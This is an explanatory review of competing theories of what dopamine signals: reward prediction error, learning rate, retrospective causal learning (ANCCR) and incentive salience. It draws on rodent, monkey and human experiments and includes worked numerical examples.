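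Dopamine seems to help cause latent inhibition, because raising or lowering it with optogenetics during the early exposures changed later learning. Early in training, a larger dopamine response to a cue was also associated with faster fear learning, which is hard to explain if the response signaled that the cue was good. The recordings are less conclusive because they came from only five mice and the difference in peak dopamine between the new and familiar cues was not statistically significant, although the response to the new cue lasted longer.

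### How the prediction-error account can respond

Schultz attributes many of these findings to the unselective burst that precedes the dopamine response to an event's value. This burst grows with the event's intensity, novelty and resemblance to a reward. If, for example, a shock added one spike in the first tenth of a second and removed one over the next three tenths, a slow sensor might hide much of the fall.

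Furuyama, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum*, found a pattern of this kind. Loud noise lowered dopamine in the accumbens in every animal, with a brief rise at onset in some, and raised it in the tail. Kutlu and colleagues also saw dopamine fall below baseline in response to a shock cue after long training. However, their mice had already learned to fear the cue while it still raised dopamine, so a negative value signal in the accumbens did not drive their initial learning. An early, unselective burst also does not explain why some of the neurons Matsumoto and Hikosaka recorded tracked the probability of an air puff.

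Differences between projections may explain some of the remaining conflicts. *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* describes two studies in which dopamine inputs to the ventral part of the accumbens responded to unpleasant events as well as to rewards. A fibre placed slightly lower could therefore record a different signal. But this explanation limits the RPE account to certain dopamine neurons.

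Novelty has its own explanation within the RPE account. In 2002 Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed that a new event adds a bonus to the ordinary error. An animal that never tries anything new cannot discover that it is good, so a bonus could be useful even if most new things turn out to be worthless. The bonus could work in two ways:

- **Novelty bonus:** The animal treats a new sound as a reward of, say, 0.3, and this amount shrinks as the sound becomes familiar. The animal will give up some ordinary reward to find new things.
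- **Shaping bonus:** The new sound adds 0.3 to the error when it starts and, without discounting, subtracts 0.3 when it ends. Dopamine should rise and then dip. The total is zero, so the bonus encourages exploration during learning without changing which behaviour is best in the long run.

Menegas and colleagues' recordings count against both versions. If novelty adds to the RPE, the response should appear in the ventral striatum, but new odours produced no response there, even on the first trial. They did produce one in the tail of the striatum, where dopamine makes mice keep their distance from new objects. Kutlu and colleagues, however, found a response to novelty in the accumbens core. They used white noise, which may have been more intense than an odour, and measured dopamine release instead of activity in axons, so these differences might explain the conflicting results. Menegas and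 colleagues also suggest that past experience may lead animals to expect reward from some kinds of novelty, so a bonus could appear in one task but not another.

### Information that cannot change the reward

In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka gave thirsty monkeys a choice between two coloured targets. Either choice led to a large or small drink, with equal probability, a few seconds later. After choosing one target, the monkeys saw a symbol that showed which drink was coming, while after the other they saw a random symbol. They could not use the information to get more water, but they came to choose it on most trials. They also preferred to get the information sooner.

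Dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the target that led to information. The same neurons also signalled how much water to expect, and their response to information was related to how strongly the monkey preferred it.

This is a puzzle for any account based only on the value of the water. If the large drink is worth 1 and the small one 0, the informative target leads to a symbol worth 1 half the time and a symbol worth 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The other target always leads to a symbol worth 0.5. A TD learner should therefore value the two targets equally and have the same prediction error when either appears.

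Most experiments cannot separate information from value in this way. Bouret, Ravel and Richmond (2012) found in *Complementary neural correlates of motivation in dopaminergic and noradrenergic neurons of monkeys* that dopamine neurons responded most strongly to the first cue in a series of trials, which was also the most informative. But this cue probably changes the expected reward more than later ones do, so an ordinary RPE could explain the response.

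The simplest solution to the puzzle is to count information as a reward. If information is worth 0.1, the informative target has a value of 0.6 and the RPE equation works as before. In a 2015 experiment by Tommy Blanchard and colleagues, monkeys gave up some water to get advance information, which is evidence that they valued it. The explanation would be circular if the dopamine response were the only such evidence. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also reported in 2011 that neurons in the lateral habenula, a region that inhibits dopamine neurons, signalled when information was unexpectedly available or unavailable.

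Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues proposed in 2016 that advance information is attractive because of the pleasure of looking forward to a reward, rather than for its own sake. In their theory, the prediction error caused by good news strengthens this pleasure. If the pleasure were only proportional to the expected reward, the informative and random targets would be equally attractive. For example, if knowing that a large drink is coming gives 0.2 of anticipation, the informative target gives 0.2 half the time and the random one gives 0.1 every time. If the prediction error raises the 0.2 to 0.4, the informative target gives an average of 0.2 and becomes the better choice. The theory predicts that people will want advance information more when they have longer to look forward to the reward, and the group's experiments confirmed this.

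Brain imaging also partly supports this view. Caroline Charpentier and colleagues reported in 2018 that activity in people's midbrain and nucleus accumbens reflected the chance to learn about possible gains but not about possible losses. A signal for information in general should have reflected both. The orbitofrontal cortex responded to the chance of information in either case, so the brain may value knowledge for more than one reason.

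### Dopamine as a learning rate

Salient and novel events might also affect dopamine because an animal should learn more from them. Menegas and colleagues suggest that dopamine in the tail of the striatum controls how readily an animal learns about a cue, while dopamine in the ventral striatum supplies the prediction error. In 2023 Coddington, Lindo and Dudman proposed that even the dopamine from the VTA to the ventral striatum sets how fast an animal learns, and that another signal determines what it learns.

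Their model uses policy learning. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and a policy learner adjusts its actions directly instead of first learning how much reward to expect. In simplified form,

change in policy = learning rate × performance error × trace of recent activity

The performance error reflects how much better or worse than usual the latest attempt went. Dopamine sets the learning rate. If the trace is 1, the performance error is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the policy changes by their product, 0.02. Doubling the dopamine signal doubles the change to 0.04. If the performance error is −0.2, the same extra dopamine makes the animal abandon the behaviour faster. In the RPE account, by contrast, extra dopamine should strengthen whatever the animal has just done.

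The researchers tracked the face and body movements of untrained mice as they learned that a cue predicted water. The size of a mouse's first dopamine responses to water was related to how its behaviour developed, but not to how its dopamine response to the cue developed. The researchers also stimulated dopamine neurons at a strength matched to natural responses. Several of the effects matched a neural network in which dopamine set the learning rate, and did not fit value learning. In The Transmitter, Dudman compares learning to steering a boat to explain why the dopamine signal should shrink as behaviour improves. Large corrections near the right course make the boat overshoot.

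Paton told The Transmitter that policy learning explains some of dopamine's effects better than the traditional model does, but that TD learning could still take place in the VTA and striatum. This does not fully settle the dispute, because Coddington and colleagues' claim is about the same pathway. Mah and colleagues found more direct evidence against the theory in rats, whose learning rates changed without a matching change in dopamine release in the accumbens core.

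The experiment in which dopamine stimulation overcame blocking is also hard to explain with a pure learning-rate theory. The rats already predicted the reward, so if the error was zero, multiplying it by a higher learning rate would still have produced no learning. Policy learning may explain the result, because an animal can predict a reward perfectly and still be slow to collect it, which leaves a performance error to learn from.

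## Dopamine as a signal for finding the causes of reward

A TD learner predicts what will follow each moment and corrects its predictions as it goes. Namboodiri's group argues that animals mostly learn in the other direction, by looking back through memory for the cause when something important happens. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a theory called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR, pronounced "anchor"). In the theory, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. Because the animal starts from the reward, it also doesn't have to keep track of the time since every cue.

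### From the reward back to the cue

The theory has four steps:

1. Every event leaves a memory trace that fades with time. The traces let the animal estimate how often each event occurs.
2. When a reward arrives, the animal compares the strength of a cue's trace with its average strength. If the trace is stronger than average, the cue precedes reward more often than chance would explain.
3. The animal uses Bayes' rule to turn "how often does the cue precede reward?" into "how often does reward follow the cue?"
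4. It combines the two answers and subtracts whatever another cause already explains. Dopamine signals the result, plus the worth of the event itself if it is a reward. A cue with a large enough signal becomes meaningful too, and the animal starts to look for the causes of the cue.

Leaving out the correction for chance, the third step is

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue precedes reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

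Suppose an animal hears a tone 100 times and gets ten rewards, each just after a tone. The tone preceded every reward, so the first probability on the right is 1. There were ten rewards for 100 tones, so the ratio is 0.1, and reward follows the tone 10 per cent of the time. The tone is therefore a poor predictor of reward, even though it is the only candidate for the cause.

The two probabilities can also change separately:

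| Experience | Rewards preceded by the tone | Tones followed by reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tones, ten of them with reward | 100% | 10% |
| The same, then many tones without reward | 100% | Falls towards 0% |
| The same 100 tones, plus ten rewards without a tone | 50% | 10% |

In the second row, the backward-looking memory persists because the animal updates it only when a reward arrives. Most of the disputed experiments depend on this feature of the theory.

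This causal account is compatible with latent inhibition, the slow learning about a familiar cue. Encountering the cue without reward raises the cue's background rate, so the animal needs more pairings to establish that the cue precedes reward more often than chance.

Uchida points out in The Transmitter that TD learning also works backward, because an error at the reward changes the values of earlier states. He thinks the two models differ mainly in what the animal learns. In TD learning, the animal computes expected reward at every moment, whereas in ANCCR it learns how often one event precedes another, mainly when something meaningful happens.

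In simulations, ANCCR reproduces many of the classic results, including blocking and the shift of the dopamine response from reward to cue. The usual experiments therefore cannot show which theory is right.

### Eleven tests

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which they expected the theories' predictions to differ. They measured dopamine in mice with a fluorescent sensor, and chose the core of the nucleus accumbens because the evidence for RPE is strongest there.

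In the simplest test, eight mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the drops grew over time in every mouse. If dopamine signals RPE, the response should have been largest for the first drops, which the mice had no reason to expect, and then shrunk slightly as they learned that sugar water was common there. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they do not seem to have needed time to discover that they liked it. The response was also larger after a longer wait, whereas an RPE should be larger when a reward comes sooner than expected.

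The researchers then taught mice that sugar water came three seconds after the start of a tone. Dopamine began responding to the tone days before the mice began to lick in anticipation (day 4 compared with day 12 in one example). When the delay increased to nine seconds, the mice soon adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the tone barely changed. With a discount factor of 0.72 per second, as in one of the dopamine neurons that Masset and colleagues recorded, the extra six seconds should have reduced the tone's value by 86 per cent. When the sugar water stopped coming, the dopamine response to the tone remained above zero long after the mice had stopped licking.

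Some of the other tests rule out only simple versions of TD learning. In one, the researchers presented two cues in sequence before the reward. They expected a TD learner to develop a response to the later cue before the earlier one, but the two dopamine responses grew together and then separated. A TD learner with an eligibility trace can produce the same pattern. If its learning rate is 0.5 and the trace halves at each step, the first trial gives the later cue a value of 0.5 and the earlier cue a value of 0.25. On the second trial, the error is 0.25 at both cues. On the third, it is 0.5 at the earlier cue and 0.25 at the later one.

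Unlike Amo and colleagues, the researchers found no backward shift in the dopamine signal during the delay, but a TD learner with an eligibility trace does not necessarily produce one.

In another test, the tones came at random, so a second tone sometimes sounded before the reward for the first had arrived. A simple TD learner restarts its clock at the second tone and predicts that the reward is further away, which produces a negative error. The mice's dopamine rose instead, though less than it did to the first tone. But a learner that could keep track of two rewards at once would also have a positive error.

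Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every set of states a TD learner might use, which is why Namboodiri complains that the theory is unfalsifiable. The growing response to unexpected sugar water is harder to explain by choosing a different set of states, because the task had no cues and the mice had no earlier experience of it.

### Extra rewards without the cue

Contingency degradation, shown in the third row of the table above, is the reward version of Rescorla's extra shocks. Reward follows the cue as often as before, but the cue now precedes a smaller share of the rewards.

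When Jeong and colleagues did this, the dopamine response to the cue fell faster than when they stopped the rewards altogether. TD learning predicts no change if it counts only the time between cue and reward. It predicts a fall if the time between trials can also gain value, because the cue then brings a smaller improvement.

In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024) therefore used two rewards. Rats learned that one sound led to a grain pellet half the time and another led to sugar water half the time. The researchers then gave one of the two rewards between trials as well. If this raised the value of waiting, responses to both sounds should have fallen equally. But the rats checked the food port less during the sound whose reward was now also given between trials than during the other. Dopamine neurons in the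 VTA also responded less to that sound, and less dopamine was released in the accumbens.

The response to the reward was also smaller after that sound. This is hard to explain with a simple RPE account, because a rat that expects less should be more surprised when the reward comes. But the dopamine neurons responded more to a free reward than to the same reward after the sound, as RPE predicts. A TD learner that makes a separate prediction for each kind of reward might explain why only one sound lost its effect.

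The strongest evidence against ANCCR comes from Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Their mice learned that an odour, A, led to water 75 per cent of the time. One group then received extra water without warning, while another received the same amount but always after a new odour, C. Odour A preceded half of the rewards in both groups, so ANCCR predicts that the response to A should weaken by about the same amount in both.

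Unannounced water weakened the mice's licking to odour A, but announced water did not. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both groups, but less in the group with announced water. The researchers tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced this pattern.

In their explanation, the response to odour A is its value minus the value of the moment before it. Suppose odour A is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.1, so the response is 0.5. If water can come at any moment, waiting might be worth 0.3, which reduces the response to 0.3. If odour C always comes first, water is at least a few seconds away during the wait, so waiting might be worth only 0.15 and the response would be 0.45.

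This explanation depends on how the mouse represents the time between trials. A version of TD learning with perfect timing incorrectly predicted a similar fall in both groups. The best version used belief states, in which the mouse becomes more and more confident that the next trial is about to start. It also explained why mice stopped licking after an odour that meant no water, then gradually started again. Qian and colleagues chose these states to suit the task, but also trained small neural networks that received only the odours and rewards. The networks reproduced the main results and developed similar states on their own. Qian and colleagues report that both the belief-state model and the networks can also reproduce the findings of Garr's group.

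Namboodiri's group replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) that mice treat odours A and C partly as the same thing, since both lead to water. If so, some "water odour" still precedes every reward in the group with announced water, which protects the response to odour A. As evidence, they note that the mice learned about odour C unusually fast. The explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption to ANCCR after the fact, which Namboodiri criticises TD models for doing.

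New experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. The belief-state model predicts that moving odour C closer in time to its reward would further reduce the response to odour A. The generalisation account implies that replacing odour C with a light would weaken the protection, because the mice would confuse the two cues less.

### Rare rewards teach more

ANCCR has more success in explaining how much an animal should learn from each reward, which most TD models leave unspecified. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a quarter-second tone led to sugar water about a second later. Mice with 60 seconds between trials took an average of 94 trials to start licking at the tone, while those with 600 seconds took 8.8. With the longer interval, the dopamine response to the tone also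 appeared after fewer trials, 3.6 instead of 36.

| Time between trials | Trials to learn | Trials × time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The total training time needed for learning hardly changed when trials were spaced up to 600 seconds apart, so nine out of ten trials in the 60-second group were in effect wasted. The rule failed at a spacing of one hour, where it predicted learning within 1.3 trials.

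ANCCR predicts the rule because it uses Bayes' rule to combine estimates that the animal updates at different times. The animal updates its estimate of how often the cue precedes reward only when a reward arrives, but it updates its estimates of the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously. These estimates can be combined correctly only if they cover the same stretch of the past. If that stretch is an hour, it contains about 60 rewards in one group and six in the other, so each reward in the second group must change the estimate ten times as much.

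Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations:

- **Fewer trials a day:** Mice with 60 seconds between trials but only six trials a day learned no faster per trial than the ordinary 60-second group. This remained true when they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterwards.
- **Fewer sounds:** Playing other tones every minute or so did not slow the mice with 600 seconds between rewards.
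- **Fewer rewards of any kind:** Free chocolate milk between trials slowed learning only slightly, to 12 trials. If every reward counted equally, it should have taken about 27. The rate that matters therefore seems to be mostly that of the particular reward.

The TD model they tested did not reproduce the rule. When they made its learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, the model fitted the mice's behaviour fairly well, though less well than ANCCR. A modeller can therefore add an approximation of the rule to a TD model, but the rule does not follow from the TD equation.

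A rival theory also predicts much of this pattern without looking back from rewards. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, argue that animals measure time and count rewards, and learn faster from a cue that tells them more about when reward will come. The key quantity is

informativeness = rate of reward during the cue / overall rate of reward

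If a reward comes every 100 seconds on average, and always during a ten-second cue, the cue's informativeness is 10. Spacing the trials ten times further apart raises it to 100. The researchers found support for this idea by training rats with a tone that meant no food would come. When the researchers lengthened the periods between tones, the rats got more food in each period but learned more slowly. The theory predicts this slower learning, whereas a simple count of pairings does not.

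The theories make different predictions when reward follows the cue only some of the time. If half of the cues go unrewarded, both rates in the equation halve and the informativeness stays the same, so mice should need as many rewards as before. In ANCCR, however, mice should learn twice as much from each reward when rewards are twice as far apart. Burke and colleagues found that mice rewarded on half of the trials learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as mice rewarded on every trial. When only 10 per cent of tones led to reward, dopamine began to respond to the tone after a median of five rewards, close to the four in the 600-second group.

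These results favour ANCCR on how quickly learning starts, but they are less informative about how strongly an animal eventually responds. With reward on half of the trials, two of ten mice never learned to lick at the tone. The others ended up licking less than half as much as mice rewarded every time, although their dopamine response to the tone was about the same.

### Erasing a memory

When a cue stops leading to reward, animals gradually stop responding to it, which psychologists call extinction. But if the reward returns, animals usually relearn much faster than they learned the first time, so some memory of the original learning must have survived.

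Latent-cause models explain this by supposing that the animal infers a hidden change in its situation, so it keeps the old memory for the old situation and forms a new one for the new situation. In ANCCR, the animal keeps its memory that the cue precedes reward because no rewards arrive to correct it. Erasing that memory therefore requires giving the reward without the cue, a procedure that Jeong and colleagues call retrospective extinction.

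In their 2026 experiments, mice first learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time. Separate groups of mice then had different experiences while tone A went unrewarded. Afterwards, all the mice heard both tones without reward until they stopped responding, and then both tones led to sugar water again.

| Group | Experience during the extinction of tone A | Relearning of tone A |
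|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tone A alone, without reward | Fast |
| 2 | Unrewarded tone A mixed with rewarded tone B | Slow |
| 2, with dopamine inhibited | As group 2, with dopamine neurons inhibited at tone B's rewards | Fast |
| 3 | Five days of unrewarded tone A, then days of rewarded tone B | Slow |
| 4 | Unrewarded tone A first, then rewards with no tone | Slow |

Group 1 relearned tone A within a few trials. Group 2 took about as long as it had the first time, and 7 of its 19 mice never relearned the tone. Both groups relearned tone B quickly, so the mice in group 2 had not become worse at learning in general. In group 4, the free rewards slowed relearning of both tones. ANCCR predicts this because neither tone preceded those rewards.

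Some latent-cause models can explain the difference between groups 1 and 2. Because tone B still led to reward, the mice in group 2 may have inferred that their situation had not changed, and so overwrote what they knew about tone A. Group 3 is harder to explain with these models. Its first five days were the same as group 1's, so the mice should have stored the old memory safely. Yet the rewards with tone B still slowed relearning, even though they came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to tone A.

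The optogenetic experiment tested whether dopamine controls this effect. The researchers inhibited dopamine neurons in the VTA for five seconds after each reward that followed tone B. These mice later relearned tone A quickly, as though the rewards had not affected their memory of it. However, the light pushed dopamine below its normal level instead of just removing the burst. The mice might therefore have experienced the rewards as disappointments, and enough disappointments could have led them to infer that the situation had changed. A latent-cause model would also predict a preserved memory in that case. The researchers' simulated model did not behave this way, but they accept that their implementation may be the reason.

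When Garr and colleagues inhibited dopamine neurons during the free rewards, their rats still lost interest in the matching sound. This does not necessarily contradict ANCCR, because the mice of Jeong and colleagues also stopped responding to tone A when dopamine was low, and only their fast relearning showed that the memory had survived. Garr and colleagues did not report a relearning test after inhibition. If ANCCR is right, their rats should have relearned quickly in such a test.

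These results do not prove that the old memory was erased. The mice relearned at the original speed, which shows that the memory no longer helped them, but it might still exist in a form they do not use. An earlier pigeon experiment with a similar procedure gave a different result. The new effect does seem to be general, since Jeong and colleagues also found it when mice learned about alcohol or shocks.

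### Omission dips and sudden changes in value

Uchida's main objection is that ANCCR does not naturally produce some of the best-established dopamine responses. One is that dopamine dips further when an omitted reward was more likely. TD learning produces this directly because it subtracts the predicted reward. ANCCR learns from events, and a missing reward is not an event unless the modeller defines it as one. Uchida calls the assumptions needed to reproduce the dips somewhat arbitrary and untested.

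Namboodiri's group assumes that a missing reward becomes meaningful only after the animal has learned that the cue causes the reward, so the dip should appear late. In the mice that Burke and colleagues rewarded half the time, dopamine began to respond to the tone after 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip appeared only after 107. A simple TD learner should show both at about the same time. Fluorescent sensors are poor at detecting small dips, which may explain part of the gap. A TD learner could also learn the timing of a reward after learning that it will come, but this would not fit the gradual backward shift that Amo and colleagues reported.

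Uchida also argues that ANCCR does not produce a signal that follows moment-to-moment changes in value, although dopamine did follow them in his group's virtual-reality experiment. Namboodiri's group claims that ANCCR can reproduce those results, but Uchida's group examined the output of the other group's code and disagrees.

Each side currently has a model that explains its own experiments but not all of the other's. The neural networks that reproduced Qian's results did not predict the difference in relearning between groups 1 and 2. ANCCR did, but it needs generalisation between cues to explain Qian's results. A fairer comparison would fit each model's settings to one experiment and then use the same settings to predict the others. Laboratories could also repeat the group 3 experiment with recordings from single dopamine neurons, because these would show small omission dips more clearly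 than a fluorescent sensor.

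## Wanting, liking and the pull of cues

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, think dopamine mainly makes an animal want things, whereas most of the theories so far treat it as something the animal learns from. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they argued that dopamine gives rewards and their cues incentive salience, a pull that makes them attractive and hard to ignore. In their view, dopamine neither produces the pleasure of a reward nor teaches an animal to predict it. The idea builds on earlier work by the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates, who proposed that a cue takes on some of the attraction of its reward, and that this attraction depends on bodily needs such as hunger.

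### Telling the three apart

In this theory, wanting is the pull toward a reward or its cue. Researchers measure it by how readily an animal approaches a cue, how hard it works and how much it eats. Wanting need not be conscious, so Berridge and Robinson put the word in quotation marks. Learning is knowledge of what predicts what, which an animal shows by responding to a cue before the outcome arrives. Liking is the immediate pleasure of the reward.

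Liking is the hardest to measure, because an animal that eats eagerly might only want the food. Berridge used facial reactions instead. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. The experimenter squirts a solution into a rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat doesn't have to seek it, then counts the reactions in slow-motion video. The count measures something other than appetite, though it can't prove that the rat feels pleasure.

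Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that they themselves once believed dopamine caused pleasure. They changed their minds after experiments on rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, yet they reacted to sugar in the mouth as healthy rats do. Their reactions could also change, so they were not just fixed reflexes. The rats gaped at a sweet taste after training had made it aversive, and a drug that does not act through dopamine increased their liking reactions to another sweet taste. The aversion training also shows that at least one kind of learning survives this loss of dopamine, though dopamine may still contribute to learning.

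Raising dopamine increases wanting without changing liking. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into rats' nucleus accumbens. The rats pressed a lever for sugar much more when a sugar cue came on, but their facial reactions showed no extra liking for sugar.

Opioids can increase liking, but only in a few small areas of the brain called "hedonic hotspots". One is in the front half of the medial shell, the inner part of the accumbens. Susana Peciña and Berridge found in 2005 that injecting an opioid drug there increased rats' liking reactions to sugar. Elsewhere in the shell, the same drug made rats eat more without liking the taste more.

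People show a similar split between wanting and liking. Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate sweet drinks and milkshakes as highly as other people do. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more.

These results are strong evidence against the popular idea that dopamine produces pleasure, but weaker evidence against the RPE account, which doesn't depend on that idea. For example, an error signal could have trained the cocaine users' choices without their noticing. To separate wanting from learning, an experiment has to change what an animal wants before the animal can learn anything new.

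### The salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with three levers. One metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then the rat received a squirt into the mouth of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite side came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

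After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never needed it. The next day, the salt lever appeared without salt water. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

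Most of the rats also made liking reactions while the salt lever was out, before they had tasted salt while short of sodium. When the researchers later gave them the strong salt solution, they liked it. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, again before they had retasted the solution.

A TD learner with one stored value for each cue could not behave like this. Suppose training has left the salt lever with a value of −1. The injection does not change that stored value, so the lever is still worth −1 when it next appears. If no salt follows, the error is 0 − (−1) = 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value rises to −0.5 after one such trial and −0.25 after two. It approaches zero but never becomes positive.

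Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed that the present state of the body and brain adjusts the learned value at the moment the cue appears. In one version, leaving aside later rewards,

pull of the cue = learned value + log κ

where κ (kappa) is 1 if the animal's state is the same as in training. The logarithm is then 0 and the learned value stands. If salt hunger raises log κ to 2, a lever worth −1 acquires a pull of 1. But the same adjustment would also make the third lever attractive, raising it from 0 to 2. The animal must therefore apply it only to cues for salt, which means that it must remember what each lever predicts as well as how good or bad that was.

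Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that Pavlovian responses can be model-based. The lever brings a salty taste to mind, and the brain values that taste according to the body's current needs. An ordinary model-based learner would also have failed, because all its past experience of strong salt was unpleasant. In earlier experiments, rats that had to act to get salt often did not adjust their behavior until they had tasted it in the new state.

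Another way to recompute value is to treat reward as movement towards a healthy bodily state, as in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a squirt of salt water adds 2. The squirt is worth −2 to a rat at 10, because it moves the rat 2 units away from the ideal, but it is worth 2 to a rat at 6, because it moves that rat 2 units closer. A learner that has associated a lever with 2 units of salt can therefore value the lever correctly in a bodily state it has never experienced.

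Dopamine could still signal an error calculated from these new values. Dudhabhate and Costa cite an experiment in which devaluing one reward immediately reduced the dopamine response to it. The salt experiment therefore rules out a learner that has only stored values, but not the RPE account as a whole.

It is also indirect evidence about dopamine. In separate rats, the salt lever and salt hunger together increased a marker of recent neural activity in the VTA and accumbens, but the marker does not measure dopamine release. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the response of dopamine neurons to salt depends on the body's need for it. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not reduce salt appetite. That result fits the theory poorly, but it concerns the appetite for salt itself, so dopamine might still be necessary for the pull of a cue.

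### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

If a lever slides out shortly before food drops into a tray, some rats, called sign-trackers, rush to the lever and gnaw it, although gnawing it doesn't bring the food. Others, called goal-trackers, go straight to the tray and wait. Both have learned that the lever predicts food, but sign-trackers find the lever much more attractive and will work harder just to make it appear.

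*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) used this difference to separate prediction from wanting. The study measured dopamine in the accumbens core as rats learned. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to food shrank, as the RPE account predicts. In goal-trackers, the response to food persisted, even though they learned just as quickly. The groups were small (five or six rats each), but the pattern appeared both in rats bred for the relevant traits and in ordinary rats.

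The researchers then gave other rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors during seven training sessions. The drug suppressed both kinds of response. In an eighth session, without the drug, the rats prone to sign-tracking still ignored the lever, as if they had learned nothing. The goal-trackers went to the tray like rats that had never received the drug. Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine is necessary only for learning that makes a cue attractive, and so is not a universal teaching signal.

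Researchers still disagree about what this means for RPE. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* presents the difference as evidence that dopamine signals incentive salience, while *Beyond dopamine* interprets it as evidence that only sign-trackers learn from dopamine prediction errors. The drug result may also be less clear-cut than it seemed. In *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes*, blocking D2 receptors impaired only the learning of sign-tracking, but blocking D1 receptors impaired the learning of both sign-tracking and goal-tracking.

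Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, showed how a prediction-error theory could explain the original results. Their model combines two learners. The model-based learner doesn't need dopamine and computes that the tray is the best place to wait. The model-free learner uses dopamine prediction errors to store separate values for the lever and the tray. Rats that rely more on the model-free learner become sign-trackers.

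The separate values matter because the lever appears only before food, whereas the tray is always there and usually empty. Each visit that yields no food lowers the tray's value. If the lever is worth 1 and the tray 0.4, a food pellet worth 1 causes no error in a rat that has focused on the lever, but an error of 0.6 in a rat that has focused on the tray. Dopamine therefore continues to respond to food in a goal-tracker, even though the rat expects it.

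The model predicts that longer gaps between trials will produce more sign-tracking, because rats have more time to find the tray empty. *Learning what to approach* (Eshel and Steinberg, 2018) describes a test by Lee and colleagues, in which rats with 120 seconds between trials approached the lever more than rats with 60 seconds, as predicted. The dopamine results only partly matched the model. The 120-second group released more dopamine at both the lever and the food, but their dopamine response to food did not fade as it had in Flagel's sign-trackers. The 60-second group, unlike Flagel's goal-trackers, showed no significant dopamine response to food after learning. Eshel and Steinberg suggest removing the tray between trials, which should abolish the effect of the gap if visits to the empty tray cause it.

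The salt experiment also conflicts with the idea that sign-tracking depends on stored values. If it does, sign-tracking should persist after the reward loses its worth. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that it persists, although *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* notes that later work disputes this. In the salt experiment, however, rats changed their behaviour towards the lever at once, including those that had been goal-trackers in an earlier test. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a bodily need acts directly on how the brain values a taste, while making food aversive only adds a competing memory. If so, the lever's pull is partly stored and partly recomputed, and neither of Lesaint's learners fully explains it.

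### When approaching the cue costs the reward

Gnawing a lever is harmless, but the same tendency can make an animal lose food. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams lit a key shortly before giving pigeons grain, and withheld the grain if a pigeon pecked the key. Many pigeons kept pecking. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where a food cup moved away twice as fast as they ran towards it. They could reach the cup only by walking away from it, which made it follow them, but most kept chasing it.

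Standard reinforcement learning predicts that the animals will eventually learn the better response. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* reproduces the pigeons' mistakes with a model like Lesaint's, in which the key has a value of its own. This value competes with the knowledge that pecking loses food.

People have a milder form of the same problem, called Pavlovian bias. As *Safety out of control* explains, cues for reward generally prompt approach, and cues for punishment prompt inhibition and withdrawal. Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011), in *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, describe how these built-in responses can help or harm a person's choices.

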